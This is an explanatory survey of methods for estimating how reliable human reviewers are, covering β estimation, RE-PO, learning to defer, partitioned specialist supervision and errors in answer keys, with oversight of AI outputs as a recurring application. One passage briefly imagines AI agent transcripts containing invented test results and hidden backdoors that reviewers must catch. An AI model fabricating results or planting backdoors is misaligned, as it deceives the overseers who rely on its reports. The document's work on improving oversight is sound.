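To estimate β, the researchers gave the teacher a known set of rewards and asked for feedback as if those were the teacher's own goals. They then knew the gaps, so they could calculate β from the teacher's choices. They did this with four sets of rewards and five requests for feedback on each. They then used five more pieces of feedback to infer rewards that the robot didn't know.

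With simulated teachers who followed the choice rule, the estimated β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the feedback was very noisy. Twenty demonstrations can provide more information about β than 20 comparisons, because each demonstration contains many separate choices.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the reviewer picks B by mistake. With an assumed β of 1, this choice is 2.7 times as probable if B is better by 1 as if A is. With an assumed β of 5, it is 148 times as probable, so a single mistake counts as near proof that B is better. Underestimating β mostly slows learning. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

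That advice is less safe if the program also chooses what kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, the teacher was very consistent in comparisons (β = 10) and very inconsistent in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A program that assumed a β of 1 for both couldn't account for how much more reliable the comparisons were, and it learned the rewards less well.

Real people also make systematic mistakes that don't fit the choice rule. Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who were short-sighted, paid too much attention to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic or pessimistic. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a program given the exact bias.

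The researchers also tried the method with seven real people. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, which had been made difficult by adding slippery controls, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped particularly when the program could choose between the two kinds of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how much the method would help in general.

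This method would also be hard to use on reviewers of AI answers. An overseer could plant one error in one answer and three in another, but someone would still have to decide how large a reward gap that creates. Estimating each reviewer's β relative to the others' is more realistic.

### Why the most consistent reviewer isn't always the most informative

The choices of a reviewer who always picks the better output show which output is better, but not by how much. A less consistent reviewer sometimes picks the worse one, more often when the gap in quality is small, so how often they do so gives some information about the size of the gap. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) uses this to decide which reviewer to ask.

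Suppose the true gap is 3. Under the choice rule, a reviewer with a β of 4 picks the worse output about once in 160,000 comparisons, so a learner can't tell from a few hundred choices whether the gap is 3 or 4. A reviewer with a β of 0.8 picks the worse output about one time in 12, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often these mistakes occur.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated restaurant recommender that had to learn how much people care about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. The 21 simulated reviewers had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the program received a random pair of restaurants and asked the reviewer whose answer it predicted would reduce its error the most. Over 100 runs, this worked better than always asking the most consistent reviewer, asking one at random, or always asking one with a β of 1. The program started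 with highly consistent reviewers to learn which features people liked, then moved to less consistent ones to learn how strongly people liked them.

This isn't a reason to hire careless reviewers. A higher β is always preferable if the overseer only needs to know which output is better. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that the reviewers' β is known and that their mistakes follow the choice rule, and the advantage of noisier reviewers depends on both assumptions.

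### Choosing whom to ask, and when

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extended the problem to include the cost of asking and the option of not asking anyone. In its main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a student. Each conference has a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers, and the program doesn't know how useful each type is to the student. At each step, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper.

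The size of the gaps between the values of paper types matters. If application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the best conference in the example is ICLR, which averages 6.6 compared with 5.6 for ICML. If application papers are worth only 6, ICML is slightly better, at 5.2 compared with 5.0, even though the ranking of the paper types is the same.

The program tracks the probability of each possible set of values, and simulates what could happen next to decide whether to ask a professor and which one. Freedman and colleagues ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of the task, with 1,000 steps per run. It earned more reward than programs that explored at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. It also beat a version of itself that couldn't choose which professor to ask.

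The choice of professors made these comparisons easier to win. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The programs with a fixed exploration period used answers from the professor with a β of 0.01, who is right only 52% of the time even at the largest gap in the example, 7 points. The experiment therefore can't show how much the method would gain with reviewers who are all fairly competent.

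The program knew each professor's β, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a way to estimate β from choices. They simulated two reviewers with β values of 0.01 and 1, ran 1,000 steps of random actions, and scaled the estimates so that the higher one equalled 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they considered accurate. But whenever the better reviewer gets the higher estimate, the scaling makes that estimate exactly right, so most of the error must come from the other reviewer. That implies a typical error of at least 0.25 for a reviewer whose true β is 0.01, which could make someone who is guessing look like a weak but useful reviewer.

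Their second example, a simulated vaccine trial, shows how easy it is to use β on the wrong scale. The reviewers were medical tests, and the method found the best vaccine with few tests. The antigen test had a β of 1.32, so it is right 79% of the time at a gap of 1, which is plausible for such a test. But the healthiest and sickest patients in the simulation differ by 7.5 points, and at that gap the same β makes the test right 99.995% of the time. The researchers seem to have calculated β on one scale and used it on another.

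Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could be biased against people from certain educational or cultural backgrounds. A program that relied on those estimates might rarely ask these people, and would then get little data to correct the bias.

### How RE-PO estimates reliability during training

These early methods worked on small problems in which a program could consider every possible set of rewards. Language models require a simpler method, and many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, notes that such methods typically treat a pair of responses that reviewers disagree about the same as one on which they all agree.

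Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, present a method that estimates how reliable each reviewer is while it trains the language model. It can be added to DPO and similar methods, and the version published in 2026 works as follows:

1. Give every reviewer the same starting reliability η, which was 0.9 in the main experiments.
2. For each pair, use the current language model to calculate p, the probability that the response the reviewer chose is really the better one.
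3. Combine p and η into w, the probability that the reviewer's choice is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
4. Train the language model on the pair, with weight w on the reviewer's choice and weight 1 − w on the opposite choice.
5. Move the reviewer's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their choices in the current batch, then continue with the next batch.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation that uses the language model's judgment instead of other reviewers' verdicts. For a reviewer with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model gives the reviewer's choice a 50% chance of being right, and 0.5 if the model gives it only a 10% chance.

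Unlike β, reliability in RE-PO implies the same error rate for every pair, so a reviewer with a reliability of 88% is expected to choose wrongly 12% of the time even when one response is absurd. A reviewer with a β of 2 is also right 88% of the time at a gap of 1, but makes a mistake only about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 3. RE-PO therefore models misclicks and inattention better than difficulty judging close pairs.

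### What RE-PO achieved

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four training methods and used each to train two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, adjusted for answer length. Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that assumes the same small error rate for every choice.

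| Training method | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: standard | Llama: smoothing | Llama: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard version in all eight cases, and label smoothing beat RE-PO in two. The largest gain, 7 points for DPO on Mistral, is probably an overestimate. When Cao and colleagues tried seven other combinations of starting reliability and update speed for that case, the gains were between 1.6 and 4.9 points. They used the best combination in the main experiments, and part of its lead may be luck, as with reviewers chosen for their top scores.

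These results also aren't evidence about estimating individual skill, because the data didn't identify the reviewers and RE-PO treated them all as one person. The better test used MultiPref, a dataset with choices from 227 identified people. In that test, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the score from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different language model as the judge. But Cao and colleagues didn't compare this with a version of RE-PO that used one shared reliability for all 227 people, so the gains may come from discounting suspicious choices in general rather than from knowing who made them.

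RE-PO's estimates of reviewers' reliability were accurate in a simulation. Cao and colleagues gave each simulated reviewer a copy of a large preference dataset and added varying amounts of artificial error. In the test with two reviewers, they left one copy unchanged. They measured each reviewer's true reliability against GPT-4o's choices on the same pairs, and RE-PO's estimates followed it closely. But each simulated reviewer had far more labels than most people produce, and artificial errors may be easier to detect than real reviewers' mistakes. Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities, but only with unlimited data and a language model whose probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust the wrong choices.

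### Reviewers with few labels

RE-PO has no explicit shrinkage. In its basic form, which recalculates reliability from all of a reviewer's choices at once, a reviewer's only choice can push their estimated reliability to an extreme. Suppose the model gives that choice a 40% chance of being right. If that probability stays the same, the estimate falls from 90% to below 50% after six rounds and keeps falling towards zero. With a 60% chance, it would rise towards 100%.

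The gradual updates in the practical version prevent this. After one update, 90% of the estimate still comes from the starting value, and after 20 updates about 12% does. This works like shrinkage towards 0.9, except that it depends on the number of batches instead of the number of choices, so ten choices count as one update if they come in one batch and as ten if they come in separate batches. Old batches gradually lose their influence, so even after many batches the estimate is about as noisy as a simple average over 19 batches.

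### Reviewers with minority views

Like the methods that score reviewers by agreement, RE-PO counts a minority view as an error. Suppose the model gives each of a reviewer's choices a 10% chance of being right. In the basic version, the reviewer's estimated reliability falls from 90% to 50%, then 10%, then about 1%. Once it is below 50%, the model treats each of the reviewer's choices as evidence for the opposite choice.

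A more realistic dissenter agrees with the majority on most subjects. Suppose the model is 99% sure that the reviewer is right on 80% of pairs and 99% sure that they are wrong on the other 20%. Their estimated reliability then settles at about 81%. But with DPO, each choice pulls on the model in proportion to w − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary training. For the dissenting choices, this leaves about 3% of the usual pull. The reviewer is still rated fairly reliable, but their views on the disputed subject have almost no effect on the model.

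Sometimes this is what the developer wants. In one pair that Cao and colleagues examined, the task was to classify a text about a film by giving only a number. The response recorded as preferred gave the right number and then added many unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7% chance of being correct, which seems reasonable.

In MultiPref, most people had an estimated reliability close to 1, and a smaller group had much lower values. The estimates alone can't show whether this smaller group, which Cao and colleagues describe as noisy, was careless or had different preferences. Showing them some pairs twice would help tell which.

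## Predicting which cases a reviewer will get right

RE-PO gives each reviewer a single reliability across all kinds of work, and most of the other methods so far also describe a person with one or two numbers. But a reviewer's skill varies with the material. A lawyer checking an AI system's answers may catch nearly every misquoted statute but miss most arithmetic errors. An overseer who knew each reviewer's strengths could send each case to someone likely to get it right, but would have to learn those strengths from the same small supply of known-answer items.

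### What one score hides

Skill can also differ by type of flaw. Suppose a reviewer of agent transcripts catches 90% of invented test results but only 30% of hidden backdoors. On a test with eight invented results and two backdoors, the reviewer is expected to catch 78% of the flaws. If the real work contains one invented result for every four backdoors, that falls to 42%.

Scoring each subject separately leaves few items per subject, so an overseer can mistake luck for strengths and weaknesses. If a reviewer is 80% accurate in every subject and is tested on five items in each of four subjects, the chance of scoring three or fewer in at least one subject is about 70%. The chance that the best and worst subjects differ by at least two items is about 59%. For a score of three out of five, the exact 95% interval runs from 15% to 95%.

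With five items per subject and an average accuracy of 80%, the subject scores are more accurate than the overall score only if the standard deviation of the reviewer's true accuracy across subjects is more than about 16 percentage points. A physician who reviews both medical answers and tax advice may well vary that much, while a general contractor probably doesn't. Shrinking each subject score towards the reviewer's overall score is a sensible compromise.

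Even one score per person can be hard to estimate. Huang and colleagues estimated a reliability for everyone in MultiPref, the preference dataset also used to test RE-PO. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and those below 0.4 were mainly people who had labelled very few pairs. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on noisy labels, also learns one number per person. For a reliable annotator whose true expertise was 0.9, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with several answer options, but 0.28 on a dataset with only two. Most reviews of AI outputs also have two options (sound or flawed, or A or B).

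### Learning to defer

Deferral means sending a case to a human reviewer instead of accepting the AI's answer. In a method called learning to defer, a program estimates how likely the AI and the reviewer each are to be right on a given case, and defers when the reviewer's chance is higher. Suppose law and programming cases are equally common, an AI system is right 75% of the time in both, and a reviewer is right 90% of the time in law and 60% in programming. The reviewer's average is also 75%, so an overseer who knew only the averages would have no reason to prefer either. Sending only the legal cases to the reviewer raises the combined accuracy to 82.5%.

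Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train the AI and the deferral rule together. An AI that sorts pictures into ten classes normally has ten outputs, one per class, and they added an eleventh for deferral. On every training case, the method raises the output for the correct class. If the reviewer also got that case right, it raises the deferral output too. With enough data, the outputs settle at

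output for a class = P(that class is correct) / (1 + R)

output for deferral = R / (1 + R)

where R is the chance that the reviewer is right on this case. The denominators are the same, so the deferral output is the largest exactly when R is higher than the probability of the AI's best answer. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the reviewer has a 90% chance, the outputs are 0.37 and 0.47, and the program defers.

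Training an AI model together with a model of its reviewer lets a small AI model concentrate on the cases that the reviewer gets wrong. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against this for real use, because an AI that has neglected the cases left to the reviewer will do badly on them when the reviewer is unavailable. They train the AI and the model of the reviewers separately.

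Either way, the program has to learn R from examples. Each training example contains the case, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer, and image datasets often have tens of thousands of cases. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* criticises the standard approach for requiring every reviewer in a team to label the whole training set. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of reviewer answers needed by choosing which reviewers to ask about each training case, but it assumes that the correct answers are already known.

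### An early test with limited labels

Mozannar and Sontag had already tried their method with fewer human labels in 2020, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. The 50,000 training photographs had correct answers but no human answers. Each of the 10,000 test photographs had about 50 answers from online workers. They used half of this data to learn about human errors and the other half for testing, repeating this with ten random splits.

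The researchers simulated a reviewer by picking one of the workers' answers to each photograph at random. This reviewer was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. The researchers trained a model on the 5,000 photographs to predict when the reviewer would be wrong, used it to fill in the missing information for the other 50,000, and then trained the deferral system on both sets.

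| Method | Combined accuracy | Cases the AI kept | AI's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing answers | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Training first, then adjusting on the 5,000 | 96.0% | 61% | 98.1% |
| Comparing separate confidence estimates | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

Filling in the answers did about one point better than the reviewer alone. It did only 0.3 points better than the simpler two-stage method, a difference about as large as the standard deviation between splits, so the filled-in answers may have added little. Comparing separate confidence estimates did not improve on the reviewer alone.

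The figures also imply that the reviewer was right on only about 93% of the deferred photographs, compared with 95% overall. The AI kept the easy photographs, so the ones it deferred were harder on average than the full set.

This was still a lot of data. A reviewer who is 95% accurate makes about 240 mistakes on 5,000 photographs, and the model has to learn to predict these mistakes. On 100 photographs, the same reviewer would make about five. The reviewer in the experiment was also a composite of many workers, so the experiment can't show how well the method learns one person's weaknesses.

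### Inferring a reviewer's answers on unseen cases

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, try to learn those weaknesses from far fewer labels. They first train a network to classify all the cases, using the correct answers. The network learns to represent each case as a list of numbers, with similar cases close together. They then train a second model on these representations to predict whether the reviewer will be right. It learns from the few cases the reviewer has answered, and also learns to make the same prediction for a heavily altered image as for a lightly altered copy. Finally, the model fills in the reviewer's answers for the remaining cases, entering the correct answer where it predicts the reviewer will be right and a random wrong answer elsewhere.

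Predicting whether a reviewer will be right is much easier than predicting their exact answer. The method still assumes that a reviewer who makes a mistake on one case will tend to make mistakes on others that the network represents as similar. That is plausible when the reviewer lacks some knowledge, but a mistake caused by tiredness is little help in predicting how they will do on similar cases.

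Hemmer and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays using real radiologists' verdicts, treating a panel's agreed diagnoses as correct. With six of a radiologist's verdicts per class, every deferral method they tried was more accurate than the radiologist or the AI alone. On average, the systems reached 99% of the accuracy they achieved when given the radiologist's verdicts on all the cases.

That percentage may understate the loss. If the AI alone were 85% accurate and deferral with full data raised this to 88%, then 99% of the full result would be about 87%, and roughly a third of the improvement would be gone. Still, these verdicts came from real people, unlike those in most of this research.

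The method needs a new model for each reviewer. Alves and colleagues instead train one model for the whole team to predict, from the case and the reviewer's identity, whether that reviewer will be right. Training needs only one reviewer's answer per case. Predictions for reviewers with few answers draw on their colleagues' answers, while the identity lets the model adjust to each person where the data support it. They tested it on nine simulated fraud analysts whose errors depended on many features of each case. They chose this design because they considered the usual simulated reviewers, who are perfect on some classes and guess on others, too simple.

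### Placing a reviewer the system has never seen

A model that depends on reviewers' identities can't make predictions for a new reviewer. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a system on many reviewers so that it learns how reviewers in a field tend to differ. A new reviewer first answers a few items with known answers, called a context set. A radiologist, for example, could diagnose some old scans before starting a shift. A network turns the answers into a description of the reviewer, and the deferral rule uses this description and the new case to decide whether to hand the case to the reviewer. In one version, the network gives more weight to the items that most resemble the new case, so for a picture of a car it relies mainly on how the reviewer did on cars.

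Their simplest experiment shows why an average reviewer is a poor substitute for the actual one. The AI did no better than chance on one group of cases, and the three simulated reviewers were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. A system built for the average reviewer made the same decisions whichever reviewer was available. The system with context sets of 60 items never deferred to the worst reviewer and sent the whole difficult group to the best one.

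Tailor and colleagues used context sets of 50 items for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. Their system's advantage over the average-reviewer system was largest when the simulated reviewers had different specialties, and it shrank as their abilities became more alike. Without a context set, their system assigned nearly 99% of cases to the AI. The researchers call this safe, but that is true only if the AI is good enough to work alone.

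The approach also assumes that new reviewers come from the same population as the reviewers it was trained on. A system trained on hospital radiologists has no basis for estimating a retired surgeon's skill.

### From a few labels per reviewer to a working system

Tailor and colleagues needed only a small set from each newcomer, but a great many answers from the reviewers used in training. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, combined their system with the inference method of Hemmer and colleagues to reduce both. The inputs are a set of images with correct answers, and a small number of answers from each of several reviewers. The procedure has five steps:

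1. Train an image network on the correct answers, then keep it fixed.
2. Train one model for all the reviewers. For each reviewer, it reads a context set containing images, correct answers and the reviewer's answers, and predicts whether that reviewer will be right on another image.
3. Use the images that no reviewer has answered as well. When the model is at least 95% sure of a prediction for a lightly altered image, train it to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy.
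4. Let the model fill in every reviewer's answer to every image.
5. Train the deferral system of Tailor and colleagues on the filled-in answers.

A new reviewer then answers 50 known-answer items, and the system adapts without further training.

Ramgolam and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in ten classes), and 43 classes of German traffic signs. They simulated ten reviewers, each always right on eight of the ten classes, or 34 of the 43, and always wrong on the rest. Training used at least two answers per class from each reviewer, which is 20 for the ten-class sets and 86 for the signs. The final test used five reviewers from training and five new ones. The table gives the accuracy with about 100 answers per reviewer.

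| | Clothing | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per reviewer in training | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| AI alone | 90.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Reviewers alone | 82.0% | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| Deferral to an average reviewer | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Deferral adapted to each reviewer | 93.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |

These results were close to those of a system trained on all the reviewers' true answers, and Ramgolam and colleagues report that 50 answers per reviewer were enough to close most of the gap. But on the photographs and signs, most of the improvement over the AI alone came from deferring to a reviewer at all. Adapting to the individual reviewer added 1.4 to 3.3 points.

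The benefit also depends on how good the reviewers are. When the simulated reviewers knew only two of the ten classes of photographs, the adapted system was 0.9 points less accurate than the AI alone, and the average-reviewer system was 11.8 points less accurate. A system with correct estimates would not have deferred to them. The AI was also deliberately weak, because a modern image network would have made too few mistakes to give much reason to defer.

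### How far the simulated reviewers resemble people

The 50-item context set is enough for the simulated reviewers mainly because their skill is all or nothing. If a reviewer is always right on horses and always wrong on cats, an overseer can see the pattern from one item in each class. The online workers in the 2020 test were right 91.0% of the time on cats and 97.8% on horses. An overseer would need about 180 items from each class to detect a difference of that size reliably.

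Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clean starting set, in which a reviewer is consistently right or consistently wrong on each kind of input, and that a little noise in that set can do disproportionate damage. Real reviewers make mistakes on cases they normally get right, so this condition will often not be met. The method is more promising where reviewers' abilities differ sharply, such as in a team where only some members can read a particular programming language.

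The need for correct answers may be a greater obstacle in AI review. These methods save reviewers' time, but they train the image network on many cases with known answers, and anyone reviewing agent transcripts has few such cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) removes the need to collect every reviewer's answers in advance. Its system learns as cases arrive, and receives feedback only on whether the reviewer it chose was right. It still needs that feedback, which may take months to arrive, or never arrive, when a reviewer dismisses a warning about an agent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a similar record of recent results to follow reviewers whose skill changes.

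### The expertise problem in preference learning

Comparisons of two outputs raise the same difficulty, because a reviewer's choice consistency (β) may depend on what the outputs are about. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore replaced the single β with a function of the pair:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) × (r_A − r_B)))

Each simulated reviewer had a specialty. Their β was highest when both outputs were close to that specialty and fell towards zero as the outputs got further from it. Some pairs had a low β for every reviewer because the two outputs belonged to different specialties. This could happen in AI review when one answer contains a legal error and the other contains a medical one, since a lawyer and a physician would each understand only one of the two errors.

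Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested four such reviewers on two standard simulations, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a cart or to make a two-legged figure walk. The reviewers compared short recordings of the program's attempts. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

| Choice of reviewer and pairs | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random reviewer | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
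| Best reviewer for each pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best reviewer, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best reviewer, similar but informative pairs | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best reviewer clearly helped with walking. With balancing, the results varied too much for five runs to establish the gain. Choosing similar pairs keeps both recordings within one specialty, but it lowered the reward for balancing, possibly because recordings that are too similar teach the program little. The last method also favours pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

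The program was given the best reviewer for every pair, so the experiment shows only how much perfect knowledge of each reviewer's specialty would help. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that such knowledge is impossible with real people, and report that their first attempts to solve this problem suggested it would be hard. They propose inferring expertise from how a person's answers vary across similar questions, or training a model of expertise alongside the reward model.

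Later work has mostly used simpler models. Freedman and colleagues let their conference recommender choose among professors, but each professor had the same β for every question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common way to allow for differences between annotators is to give each person one β. A separate β for each subject would require many more comparisons from each person.

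### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some cases need knowledge from so many fields that no single reviewer can judge them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only about their own field. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be able to rule out heart disease.

Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes gives the correct answer, while a no rules out one option. The overseer then counts how often the AI avoids the ruled-out option. A correct AI answer always avoids it, and a wrong one hits it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoids, its accuracy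 is therefore

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the AI is 70% accurate.

Ruled-out options contain less information than correct answers, so the overseer needs more of them. Replacing one correct answer without losing precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question. That is about 4 for an AI with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, but 71 for one with 20% accuracy on sixteen-option questions.

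Yin and colleagues tested the formula on language models, mainly GPT-5-nano. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full set. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the average was 77%, close to the true 78%, but the standard error of a single estimate was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for an estimate from 300 correct answers. When the task was to match 496 Japanese financial reports to sixteen industries, the standard error was 16 points, even with 15 ruled-out options for every correct answer. Combining both kinds of label usually gave more precise estimates than using either alone.

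No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer key, so all of them were wrong, but real specialists will sometimes rule out the right answer. If there are four options and specialists fail to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field, with errors unrelated to the AI's, a 70% accurate AI will appear to be about 64% accurate. Fields may also overlap, and many tasks for AI agents have no fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest creating one for some of these tasks, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part.

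The overseer still has to measure how often specialists fail to recognise cases from their own field. But a 20-item test no longer has to cover four subjects, so all 20 items can come from the cases a specialist is most likely to confuse with those in their own field.

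## When the answer key or the choice of checked cases is wrong

A test counts a reviewer as wrong whenever they disagree with the answer key, but the people or programs that wrote the key may have made mistakes. The overseer may also check only some of the reviewer's work, and choose those cases in a way that hides the reviewer's mistakes. Adding more items solves neither problem, because it makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

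### How errors in the key change a score

For verdicts of sound or flawed, a reviewer's expected score follows the same formula as the agreement rate between two reviewers. If the reviewer's accuracy is p, the key's accuracy is q and their mistakes are independent,

score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A reviewer who is 95% accurate scores 86% against an answer key that is 90% accurate, and a perfect reviewer scores only 90%. Someone who guesses still scores 50%. The errors in the key bring reviewers' scores closer together than their real accuracies, so the reviewers are harder to tell apart. Reviewers who are 80% and 90% accurate have expected scores of 74% and 82%, so the overseer needs about 420 items per reviewer to distinguish them, instead of about 200 with a perfect key.

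An overseer who knows q can reverse the formula and recover the reviewer's accuracy, but only if the mistakes really are independent. In general,

score = 1 − reviewer's error rate − key's error rate + 2 × share of items both get wrong

A reviewer who is 95% accurate can score anything from 85% to 95% against the same 90%-accurate key, depending on how many of their mistakes are also in the key. A reviewer who makes exactly the key's mistakes scores 100%, although their true accuracy is 90%. Even a reviewer who is 85% accurate scores 95% if their mistakes include all of the key's, five points more than a perfect reviewer would score.

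When flaws are rare, a small number of errors in the key can badly distort the hit rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the key marks all 50 as flawed, along with 19 sound outputs. The key is 98% accurate. A perfect reviewer rejects only 50 of the 69 outputs marked as flawed, so their measured hit rate is 72%, and the overseer will think the reviewer misses more than a quarter of the flaws.

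### Keys written by colleagues or by an AI

Shared mistakes are likely when the people who made the key come from the same pool as the reviewers. If everyone learned from a guide that wrongly lists a certain kind of citation as acceptable, the key will contain that mistake, and a reviewer who notices it will lose points. A key can also resemble one person's work more than another's. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scores the same annotators' work against two keys for a multilingual benchmark. In every language, the key delivered with the benchmark favours one annotator, matching the passages that person marked more often. A second key, made by reviewers, doesn't show this pattern. An overseer who used only the delivered key could mistake the resemblance for skill.

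An AI can write an answer key cheaply, but it may make one kind of mistake more often than another. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compares a panel of language models with a human expert, the paper's author, on 500 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel flagged 97.4% of the translations in which the author found an error. But the author found an error in only 64.5% of the translations the panel flagged, mainly because the panel reported minor errors in translations that the author considered valid.

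If the panel's labels were used as the answer key, a reviewer who agreed with the author on every translation would have a measured hit rate of about 64%. A reviewer who copied the answers of a similar AI would probably score higher. The 500 translations were not a random sample, and the comparison relies on one person's judgment, so other material could give quite different figures. Still, an overseer should compare an AI-written key with expert verdicts before using it to score people.

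Quality checks don't guarantee a correct answer key either. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a recheck of 100 human annotations that described research papers and had passed quality assurance. The recheck found 26 of them wrong, often because the annotators had mistaken human-written labels for machine-generated ones. It used the outputs of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so some of the 26 may be the model's mistakes rather than the annotators'.

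### One experiment scored against two keys

A faulty or disputed answer key can also change conclusions about whether AI helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students, aged 15 to 18 and with no medical training, to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student judged all the images twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with help from an AI program, and the researchers randomised the order.

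In the session with AI, the students first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw the program's diagnosis, its confidence and a heat map of the image, and could change their answer. The researchers wanted a plausible but imperfect assistant, so they chose a set of images so that the program's diagnosis matched the original label for 70% of them.

The first key was those original labels from a public repository, which marked 25 images as showing osteoarthritis and 25 as not. For the second key, a radiologist and two radiology residents independently graded each image from 0 to 4 without seeing the original labels, then met to settle disagreements. Grade 0 counted as negative, grade 1 as indeterminate, and grades 2 to 4 as positive. None of the images had grade 1 in the repository, but the panel gave that grade to 23 of the 50. The panel also changed five labels from negative to positive and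 none from positive to negative.

With the repository's labels as the answer key, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with AI, a clear benefit. With the panel's labels as the key, and only the 27 images the panel could classify, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The table shows the effect of AI for different combinations of key and images. An odds ratio above 1 means the students were right more often with AI, and a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

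| Key | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | 27 that the panel could classify | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | 23 indeterminate | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Panel | 27 that the panel could classify | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as negative | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as positive | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

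On the 27 images, the two keys give nearly the same result, so the five changed labels made little difference. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images. The program had learned from the repository's labels on other X-rays, and on these 23 images it mostly moved students towards the repository's answer. The panel considered the correct answer impossible to determine from these images, so it is unclear whether the students became more accurate.

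The program may still have helped, because the second analysis's 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the 1.23 found with the first key. Baltay and colleagues also compared the students' answers immediately before and after they saw the program's diagnosis. On the 27 images, students changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a gain of 1.5 percentage points that was barely statistically significant.

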